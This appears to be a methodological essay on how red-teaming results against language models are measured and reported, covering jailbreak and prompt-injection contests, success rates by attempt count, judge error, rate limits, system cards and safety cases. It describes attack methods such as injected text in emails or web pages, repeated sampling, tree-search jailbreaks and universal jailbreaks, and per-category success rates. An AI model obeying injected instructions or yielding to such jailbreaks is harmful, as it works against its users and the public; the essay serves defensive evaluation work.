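| What they saw | The chatbot's answers and a hint about the defence | The agent's responses and a quick verdict, but not the model's name | The conversation so far, the exact action to trigger and the agent's response, but not the model's name |
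| Attempts | 279,675, or about 18 each | 1.8 million, or about 900 each | 271,588, or about 585 each |
| What succeeded | 3% to 6% of those who reached the hardest level beat it | Over 62,000 attempts, covering every behaviour on every model | 8,648 attempts, with at least one success against each of 13 models |

The number of attempts varied widely between people, which the averages don't show. In the injection contest, the 50 most active participants made about 88% of the attempts. They averaged roughly 4,800 each, compared with about 80 for the other 414 people. On Crucible, the median user made 18 attempts and the most active user made 37,698.

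Success rates also depend heavily on whether one counts attempts or goals. In the spring contest, attacks succeeded in 1.5% of chats with the most robust model and 6.5% of chats with the least robust (Gray Swan, 2025). But the top five contestants each made 924 distinct breaks, counting only one for each combination of model and behaviour. With 22 models and 44 behaviours, at most 968 breaks were possible, so each of the five achieved at least 95% of them.

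In the late-2025 contest, success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini in all 37. Their failure to break Opus 4.5 in the other 24 is fairly strong evidence of its robustness there, because they made about 12,000 attempts against it overall and could see the conversation they were attacking.

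Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would rarely have that view, and call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That claim seems too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same view could succeed more often. OpenAI reports that its GPT-Red did better than people on a replica of this contest.

Human contests can also make the attacker's task harder than automated tests do. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, a human attack counted only if the assistant completed both the malicious task and the user's task, while an automated attack only had to get the malicious task done.

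### Whom do the contestants represent?

*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the US government centre that tested DeepSeek's models, says contests are valuable because they show what "dedicated adversaries can find". "Dedicated adversaries" describes the leading contestants well. One of the five who tied on 924 breaks works in application security and as a red-team engineer for Gray Swan itself. In the injection contest, five families of attacks worked across many scenarios and models, and four people each wrote all the attacks in one of those families.

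Most participants are less capable. On Crucible, 41% of users never solved a challenge. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in which 504 people registered and 217 took part. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, but about 34% solved the last one. The strongest contestants are therefore a better model for a determined attacker than the average contestant, who more closely resembles a curious one.

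Prizes also affect what contestants try. According to the rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, the $171,800 in prizes mostly rewarded the number of breaks. Speed decided ties, and the top ten contestants got job interviews. A second break of the same behaviour on the same model earned no extra points, so contestants had a reason to move on as soon as something worked. A criminal might instead spend weeks making one profitable attack reliable.

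When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. This unreliability is a bigger problem for a fraudster, who may need an attack to work every day, than for a contestant, who needs it to work only once.

The rules also required contestants to write every attack by hand, use only one account and keep their discoveries private until 30 days after the contest. A criminal group or an intelligence agency could automate its attacks, share what worked and spend far more than $9,262, the most that anyone in the top ten earned.

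Human testers may lack expertise that some real attackers have. Li and colleagues also tested a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of dangerous biology. The testers had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled to succeed within 30 minutes, so the researchers removed the time limit, and the testers worked for 240 hours in total. They succeeded more often than the automated attacks but less often than they had on the HarmBench goals. The researchers suggest that an attacker might need specialist experience to recover such knowledge.

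Perhaps the biggest difference is that contestants can't get into trouble. Gray Swan invited them to attack, so they could fail a thousand times and lose only time. Dziemian and colleagues also asked providers to switch off the filters that normally surround some of the models. Gray Swan has since moved closer to real conditions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the company repeated the injection contest through August 2026 and set up a three-week bounty for attacks on agent software in actual use.

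### What a provider can do about repeated attempts

The provider of a deployed product can limit how quickly someone sends messages, end a session after repeated warnings, or suspend the account. Each measure reduces the number of attempts an attacker can make (the effective query budget). Li and colleagues didn't penalise their testers for extra messages, and they suggest exploring rate limits in future defences.

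Such limits can also catch honest people. Pfister and colleagues therefore use a threat model that treats attackers and ordinary users separately. Both take part in sessions, each a series of messages and replies. Security is the share of attackers who never succeed in a session, and usability is the share of honest sessions that the defence doesn't interrupt. The developer chooses a weight *λ* between 0 and 1 and tries to maximise

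(1 − *λ*) × security + *λ* × usability.

A system that blocks every message is perfectly secure but unusable. Measuring usability only by whether messages are blocked misses subtler harm, though, because strong defensive instructions made the chatbot's ordinary answers shorter even when it didn't refuse.

Pfister and colleagues then used the recorded Gandalf sessions to estimate the effect of ending a session after the defence had flagged three messages. They looked only at attacks that had got past all the defences. With the strongest combined defence, the rule would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players had already had three earlier messages flagged. Players who knew about the rule might have been more careful, so the real benefit could be smaller.

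A simple model shows why the rule can work so well. Suppose each attempt independently succeeds without being noticed with probability *p*, and triggers a flag with probability *f*. The attacker's chance of succeeding before the third flag is

1 − (*f* / (*f* + *p*))^3.

If *p* is 0.1% and the defence flags half of all attempts, the attacker gets about six attempts and has a 0.6% chance of success. If the defence flags only 5% of attempts, the attacker gets about 60 and has a 6% chance. Without this limit, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance. A filter that misses most attacks can therefore still be useful if the provider keeps count of the ones it catches.

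False alarms can cut off honest users. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, someone who sends 100 messages in a session has about an 8% chance of being cut off. A higher threshold for cutting users off would reduce that chance but give an attacker more attempts.

A rate limit spreads attempts over time without reducing the total. At 50 messages a day, the 10,000 attempts allowed in the Best-of-N experiments would take 200 days, during which the provider could notice the pattern or replace the model. Measures tied to an account also depend on how well the provider recognises a returning person, so a published limit per account isn't necessarily a limit per attacker.

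Limits on users do much less against prompt injection, because the attacker who planted the text may not have an account with the provider. One web page can also reach many assistants. If an injection works 0.5% of the time and 10,000 assistants read it, about 50 will follow it, even though the attacker wrote only one text and no user did anything suspicious.

In a test on a live email assistant, such a limit interrupted the attackers only by disabling their target. Willison (2026) describes how Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 and try to make it reveal a secret. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and none succeeded. The flood of email got the Google account receiving the attacks suspended.

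The attackers averaged three emails each, so the test provides little evidence about persistent attackers. In his account of the test, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) says that someone who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. The assistant may also have been unusually suspicious. When one person congratulated it on its popularity, it replied that this might be an attempt to build rapport before asking for sensitive information.

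To estimate the risk to a deployed system, a reader needs to know how the attack success rate grows with repeated attempts and how many attempts the provider allows. VentureBeat compared what developers' 2026 safety documents report on prompt injection. Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 4.8 gives success rates after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a benchmark drawn from the spring 2025 contest, while OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gives a single score on known attacks. If a service reliably stopped attackers after about ten attempts, Anthropic's 10-attempt rate would be the most relevant of its three figures, but a reader couldn't adjust OpenAI's single score for that limit.

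### Errors in both directions

A simulated attacker can be stronger than a real one in some ways and weaker in others in the same test. The late-2025 contestants saw more of the conversation than a stranger could, and nobody suspended their accounts, but they had to make each attack work in a single turn. These differences don't necessarily cancel out, and counting them isn't enough to work out their net effect.

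How to interpret a result depends on whether the simulated attackers were weaker or stronger than real ones. The 2024 testers had only 30 minutes per goal and no access to the model's internals, yet they succeeded on more than half of the goals against each defence. An attacker with the same skill and more time would do at least as well, provided the service didn't intervene, so those results are a serious warning. The failure of 6,000 emails is harder to interpret, because most of the people who sent them had little chance to learn from their attempts.

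## How should a red-team result be stated?

Unless the tester describes the simulated attacker, readers can't judge whether it was stronger or weaker than a real one. Chouldechova and colleagues explain when success rates can be compared. They treat a success rate as an estimate of something larger than the sample, as a pollster treats a poll.

Suppose a new jailbreak succeeds on 65% of the goals in a test and an older one succeeds on 40%. The new jailbreak did better on the test, but it is less certain to do better on other goals of the same kind, because the test included only some of them. Calling it the better jailbreak also requires deciding that jailbreaks should be judged by this success rate rather than by their cost or how long they keep working.

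The threat model, the triple (*s*, *D*, *C*) of success criterion, goals and conditions, defines the quantity that the success rate estimates. If the attacker gets one answer per goal, the quantity is

*α* = P(*s*(*R*, *G*) = 1),

where *G* is a goal drawn at random from *D* and *R* is the answer that the attack gets under the conditions *C*. If the attacker gets *K* answers, *α* is instead the probability that at least one of them meets the criterion.

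Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of two success rates. The quantities the rates are meant to measure must be worth comparing (conceptual coherence), and each test must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity).

### The best of 392 answers against one

Their main example fails the first condition. Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own method and 31% for GCG, but they counted the best of 392 answers for their method and a single answer for GCG. They got the 392 answers by giving the model the unchanged request eight times at each of 49 combinations of the settings that control how it picks its words. Even if each answer has only a 1% chance of success, 392 answers include at least one success 98% of the time. A fairer test would have tried 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produced during its search.

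Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, collecting 49 answers to every request at each setting. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, about 20% of single answers succeeded at nearly every setting, so the settings hardly mattered to an attacker with one try. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with temperature.

Both can be true because the average doesn't show how the chance of success varies across requests. At higher temperatures, that chance fell for many requests, but fewer requests had almost no chance, so more succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

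Repeating a request is a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreak methods on the same requests, with about 50 tries each, the best method succeeded on 88% for this model and most succeeded on less than 60%. The judges differed, so the five-point gap means little. The repetition test also assumes an attacker who can set the temperature, which people using a chat website usually can't. Still, a jailbreak that gets 50 tries should at least beat 50 plain repetitions before anyone calls it effective.

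### Harmless goals and mistaken judges

Some of that 83% probably comes from requests that were never harmful. One of the 160 requests is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's usage policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

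The judge's errors also distort the success rate. Write TPR for the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR for the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. With one attempt per goal, the expected success rate is

TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*).

This explains why the two equally safe systems in the earlier example, each with a true rate of 50%, score 60% and 46%. On one system, the judge correctly flags 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 30% of the failures, so the expected rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 60%. On the other, it correctly flags 76% of the successes and wrongly flags 16% of the failures, which gives 46%.

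A tester who knows the error rates can turn the formula round:

*α* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the first system, this gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), the true rate of 50%. The correction also magnifies chance variation, here by a factor of 1/0.6, or about 1.7. False alarms matter most when the target is robust. If the measured rate is 2% and the judge wrongly counts 2% of failed attacks as successes, the best estimate of the true rate is zero.

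The choice of judge can reverse the ranking of models by attack success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which the success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge. They recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method.

### A template

Most of what a reader needs fits into one long sentence:

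> *Attacker model* attacked *target*, which had *safeguards* switched on. According to *judge*, it achieved *x*% (95% interval *l* to *u*) of *n* goals from *source* within *q* queries per goal. It refused *a*% of the goals. The attacker had *access* and *knowledge of the defence*, adapted by *kind of adaptation*, and used *computation*. The judge misses *m*% of real successes and wrongly counts *f*% of failures as successes.

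The table shows it filled in for the imaginary Laboratory B, which gave its attacker a thousand attempts at each of 100 goals and reported 2%. The last column gives the reason each item matters, mostly based on results from earlier sections.

| Item | Laboratory B's entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Target and safeguards | Version 3 of the chatbot, output filter on | Safeguards lowered one 200-attempt success rate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat |
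| Attacker model | An open 70-billion-parameter model with ten suggested tactics | Four versions of one small model ranged from 27.5% to 70% with the same number of attempts |
| Attacker's refusals | 0% | If the attacker refuses 40 of 100 goals, the rate for a willing attacker could be 30% or 70% |
| Goals | 100 from a public list | The computing power needed for a jailbreak varied about fivefold between kinds of harm |
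| Queries | 1,000 per goal | An attacker with one try may look harmless and still succeed by the thousandth |
| Access | Text answers only | Attackers who also saw word probabilities needed about a tenth as many queries |
| Knowledge of the defence | None | Knowing how the defence MELON works raised success from 76% to 95% |
| Adaptation | Revises after each answer, weights fixed | Attackers with a memory succeeded in 13 of 36 runs, and those without in none |
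| Computation | $5 per goal | The query count leaves out drafting and training |
| Judge | A model flags answers and experts check each flag; misses 10%, no known false alarms | One false alarm per thousand answers would mark 63% of safe goals as broken |
| Result | 2%, interval 0.2% to 7% | Two successes in 100 goals are compatible with a true rate of 7% |

The judge's error rates must refer to the same unit as the result. Laboratory B's judge reads a thousand answers per goal, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per answer could produce up to one false alarm per goal on average.

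The sentence also has to make the counting rule clear. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers that used "Top-1" to mean different things. In one, a goal counted as a success if any of the attack's variations worked on it. In another, the researchers picked the single variation that worked on the most goals and reported its success rate. The first rule fits an attacker who can write a new prompt for every goal, and the second fits one who reuses a template. Papers also differ in whether the researchers developed the attack on the same goals they used to score it.

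### Rewriting a headline

Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, describes AI4I's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. The headline claim of the June version is that the tree-search attack TAP broke Opus 4.8 on 11.5% of goals and Fable 5 on 6.1%. With the template, it becomes:

> An open model with its refusals removed achieved 11.5% of 7,826 goals from a curated list against Claude Opus 4.8 (95% interval 10.8% to 12.2%) and 6.1% against Claude Fable 5 (5.6% to 6.6%), according to a majority of three judge models. The attacking model had up to three rounds of TAP per goal, saw only text, and revised its prompts after each round.

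The intervals follow from the counts, 901 and 477 successes. A later revision identifies the attacker as a version of Qwen3-32B. Several items remain blank:

- Judge's error. Franco read small samples of the flagged answers, but no one has compared the judges with human experts at scale. The judges also saw only answers that a faster scoring model had already flagged, so they couldn't recover successes it had missed.
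- Queries per goal. TAP's settings would allow at most 24 if the program follows the original method, but the study doesn't give the number it used.
- Computation. The study gives no figure.
- Attacker's refusals. Franco writes that they never affected the results, because the attacker was uncensored, but gives no count.
- Knowledge of the defence. The attacker saw only text, but the study doesn't specify what it knew about Anthropic's safeguards.
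- Safeguards. Franco notes that the study doesn't model production protections such as output filters, but it is unclear which ones were active.

The last gap makes Fable 5's result hard to interpret. *Behold Mythos!*, a news article on the model's release, describes classifiers that flag requests about subjects like cybersecurity and biology. The service can then refuse the request or pass it to Opus 4.8. In the revised study, Opus 4.8 returned some text in 91% of attempts and Fable 5 in 56%. Classifiers could explain many of the empty responses, as well as Fable 5's 0.4% success rate on cybersecurity goals in the June version. The study doesn't establish the cause. If the service was set to pass flagged requests on, some of the answers credited to Fable 5 came from Opus 4.8.

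Franco also calculated TAP's success rate among only the attempts that got an answer, which was 10.1% for Opus 4.8 and 9.7% for Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5 appears to resist this attack better largely because it more often fails to answer. That is plausible, but the two models answered different prompts, so these rates aren't directly comparable. A blank response also protects the public as much as a refusal, so the original rates are more relevant to the risk from the whole system.

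### The same attacks with stricter judges

For the revision, Franco replaced the three judges with five from different companies and required four votes. The headline rates fell from 11.5% to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and from 6.1% to 5.0% for Fable 5. One of the original judges had confirmed 99 to 100% of the answers it saw, so an answer needed only one more vote. (Franco writes that this judge effectively decided the vote alone, but a majority still required one of the other two.)

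The revision also adds a newer model, Fable 5.1, and shows how the results depend on the number of votes required. These figures combine TAP with PAP, the persuasion attack that makes no revisions.

| Model | One vote | Two votes | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 4.13% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 9.91% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
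| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.75% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 has the lowest attack success rate under every rule, so its lead doesn't depend on how strict the judges are, although the order of the other two does. The attacks on Fable 5.1 also used a newer Qwen model as the attacker, and Franco warns that this may have made them succeed more often. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would show whether it did.

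The study counts attempts inconsistently when it compares attack methods. Each of the six fixed templates counts as a separate attempt, while a whole TAP search counts as one. By this count, the templates succeeded 0.18% of the time against Opus 4.8 in the June version, and TAP succeeded 11.5% of the time, a rate 64 times as high. If the templates' 85 successes were all on different goals, they achieved 1.1% of the goals, and TAP's rate was about 11 times as high.

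A real attacker can also use more than one method. The four methods together produced 1,620 confirmed successes against Opus 4.8. The share of goals that at least one method achieved is therefore between 11.5%, if TAP achieved every goal that the others did, and 20.7%, if no two successes were on the same goal. An attacker who tried all four methods would achieve that share, so it would be a more useful headline figure than the best single method's rate.

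Franco concludes that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". "Reliably" overstates the result, because TAP failed on 88.5% of the goals and the study doesn't measure how often a successful attack works again. Three rounds is also not very sustained pressure. Franco adds that, with millions of interactions a day, such a rate means a steady stream of harmful answers, but 11.5% is the share of harmful goals achieved under attack, and most interactions are not attacks.

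### How two developers report their tests

System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, include some items of the template and omit others. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), three robustness tests each use a different counting rule.

The first uses a fixed set of jailbreak prompts written by attacker models such as GPT-Red. OpenAI gives the share of prompts that the model refused, with 95% confidence intervals. Half the prompts came from an attacker whose work OpenAI had kept out of the training data, which helps show whether the model can also resist unfamiliar attacks. OpenAI acknowledges that the older models scored low partly because the prompts were chosen to break them.

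In the second test, attackers hold conversations with the model and adjust their strategy. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts. The pass rate is 100% minus ASR@*n*, so it shows directly how the risk grows as attackers make more attempts. OpenAI ran both tests without its production safeguards, so the results measure the model rather than the product.

The third covers prompt injection and averages over queries. Resistance to planted text rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Like Laboratory B's 2% of attempts, this average could come from a few weak scenarios or from a small risk in all of them. If each query independently had a 0.21% chance of a successful attack, 1,000 queries would have an 88% chance of producing at least one.

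Short announcements omit most of this detail. OpenAI writes elsewhere that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In that comparison, OpenAI doesn't identify the attacker or give the number of attempts.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is especially clear about safeguards, because each section specifies which version Anthropic tested. The two versions have identical weights, with stricter and looser protections respectively. The summary also reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, but readers need to know who looked for one, and for how long, to judge how reassuring that is.

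Anthropic has also published success rates by number of attempts and by type of product. VentureBeat reports the results of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards. At 200 attempts, prompt injection had a success rate of 0% in a restricted coding environment and 78.6% in the graphical interface, so a report that named only the model could have given either figure.

Digital Applied (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.41% for adaptive prompt injection against Fable 5 in coding, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is a share of attempts, an average of 0.82 attempts succeeded per scenario. The successes could all have come from fewer than 1% of the scenarios, or been spread over as many as 82%.

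Astra's 0.21% and Fable 5's 0.41% therefore don't show that Astra is twice as safe. The attackers and tasks were different, and the two percentages may not measure the same thing.

### What a success or a failure implies

Here, one attacker is stronger than another if it can do everything the other can and possibly more. The table lists the inferences that a test supports under this definition.

| Result | For a weaker attacker | For a stronger attacker |
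|---|---|---|
| Success | It may lack something the attack needed | It can use the same attack |
| Failure | It should fail too, if the test covered its methods | It may succeed |

A confirmed success proves that an attack exists, at least on the version tested. So AI4I's result applies to anyone with a similar or better attacker model and the same access, although the exact success rate depends on the judges. The result doesn't show that a person typing requests by hand would do as well.

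A failed attack doesn't show that weaker attackers would also fail, though this is easy to overlook. If PAIR fails with 90 queries, someone with ten queries might still succeed by pasting in a prompt from a website, if PAIR never tried that prompt. Unlike a cryptographic proof, which covers all attackers within its limits, a test covers only one attacker, so the tester has to include the weaker attackers' methods explicitly. Running the known public jailbreaks alongside the adaptive attack does this with little extra effort.

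Many attackers can't be ranked by strength. An attacker using GCG sees the model's weights but produces mostly gibberish, while an experienced human tester sees only text but can hold a persuasive conversation. If one fails, that implies little about whether the other would.

### Arguing about a class of attackers

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to consider attackers it hasn't tested the model against. One way to do this is to write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections, which are meant to stop people from using its models to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, contains such an argument.

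Anthropic expects the attackers to need substantial guidance, in dozens of queries over weeks or months. The safeguards would block such guidance, so the attackers would probably have to use jailbreaks. The most worrying are "universal" jailbreaks, which work on many different requests. If these are hard enough to find, the safeguards can be good enough even if a harmful answer occasionally gets through.

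Red-teaming can test part of this argument. In a 2024 trial of a prototype with extra classifiers, Anthropic challenged people to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and nobody did. This states the failure well, because it specifies exactly what the attackers failed to do. It doesn't mean that they got no harmful answers. (The prototype also refused too many harmless questions to be practical. When Anthropic opened an improved version to the public in 2025, someone did find a universal jailbreak.)

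To extend the 2024 result to real weapon-makers, Anthropic has to assume that the participants were at least as skilled and persistent as weapon-makers are, and that a weapon-maker would need one jailbreak that works on every question. No red-team test can check the second assumption, because it depends on how people make weapons. An attacker might instead find a separate jailbreak for each question, or split the project into questions that look harmless.

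The safety case would then depend partly on whether the provider notices the attacker. An attacker who needs 30 answers, at 20 attempts each, makes 600 attempts. That gives the provider many chances to suspend the account, but a test of the model alone doesn't show whether the provider would do so. A safety case therefore needs separate evidence about monitoring, including how easily a suspended attacker can open a new account.

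### Objections to reporting so much

Many red teams look for flaws to fix and don't need a percentage. Chouldechova and colleagues say their argument doesn't apply to red-teaming that serves as an "existence proof". If an email can make an assistant resign on its user's behalf, that flaw is worth fixing whether the attack works once or every time.

But even a single finding needs a description of the attacker. In its draft scale for rating cyber jailbreaks, Anthropic scores how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into a working attack, and how easily attackers could obtain it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. A jailbreak that adds nothing to attackers' existing tools is rated 0, regardless of its other scores.

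One of Anthropic's examples is a hypothetical jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, assuming nothing else could find the flaw then. Today it rates zero, even though the model does the same thing, because attackers can find the flaw with any scanner.

A detailed statement can also look more precise than it is. The interval for Opus 4.8 ran from 10.8% to 12.2%, yet changing the judges moved the rate to 8.5%. The interval reflects only chance variation in which goals were on the list, and it is calculated as if a curated list were a random sample. A forecast such as SABER's depends on further assumptions about goals that nobody has broken yet. Testers can report the result under several judging rules, as Franco did, and write "not measured" where they have no figure. "Roughly one goal in ten,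 depending on the judges" is a fair summary of Franco's result for Opus 4.8 and is easier to defend than 11.51%.

Disclosure can also help attackers, and some details are much riskier to publish than others. Working prompts are the most obvious danger. Franco printed only the openings of the harmful replies. Results by category also carry some risk, because a criminal could learn from them which model to try. In the revised study, attacks aimed at developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model.

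The number of queries, the judge's error rates and the attacker's refusal rate are far less useful to a criminal, and readers can't interpret the result without them. If a detail is both sensitive and important, such as how a filter works, the developer can show it to an outside evaluator and publish the evaluator's verdict. Readers would still need to know whether the simulated attacker had that information, because if it didn't, a real attacker who works out the filter's design may succeed much more often than the published rate suggests.
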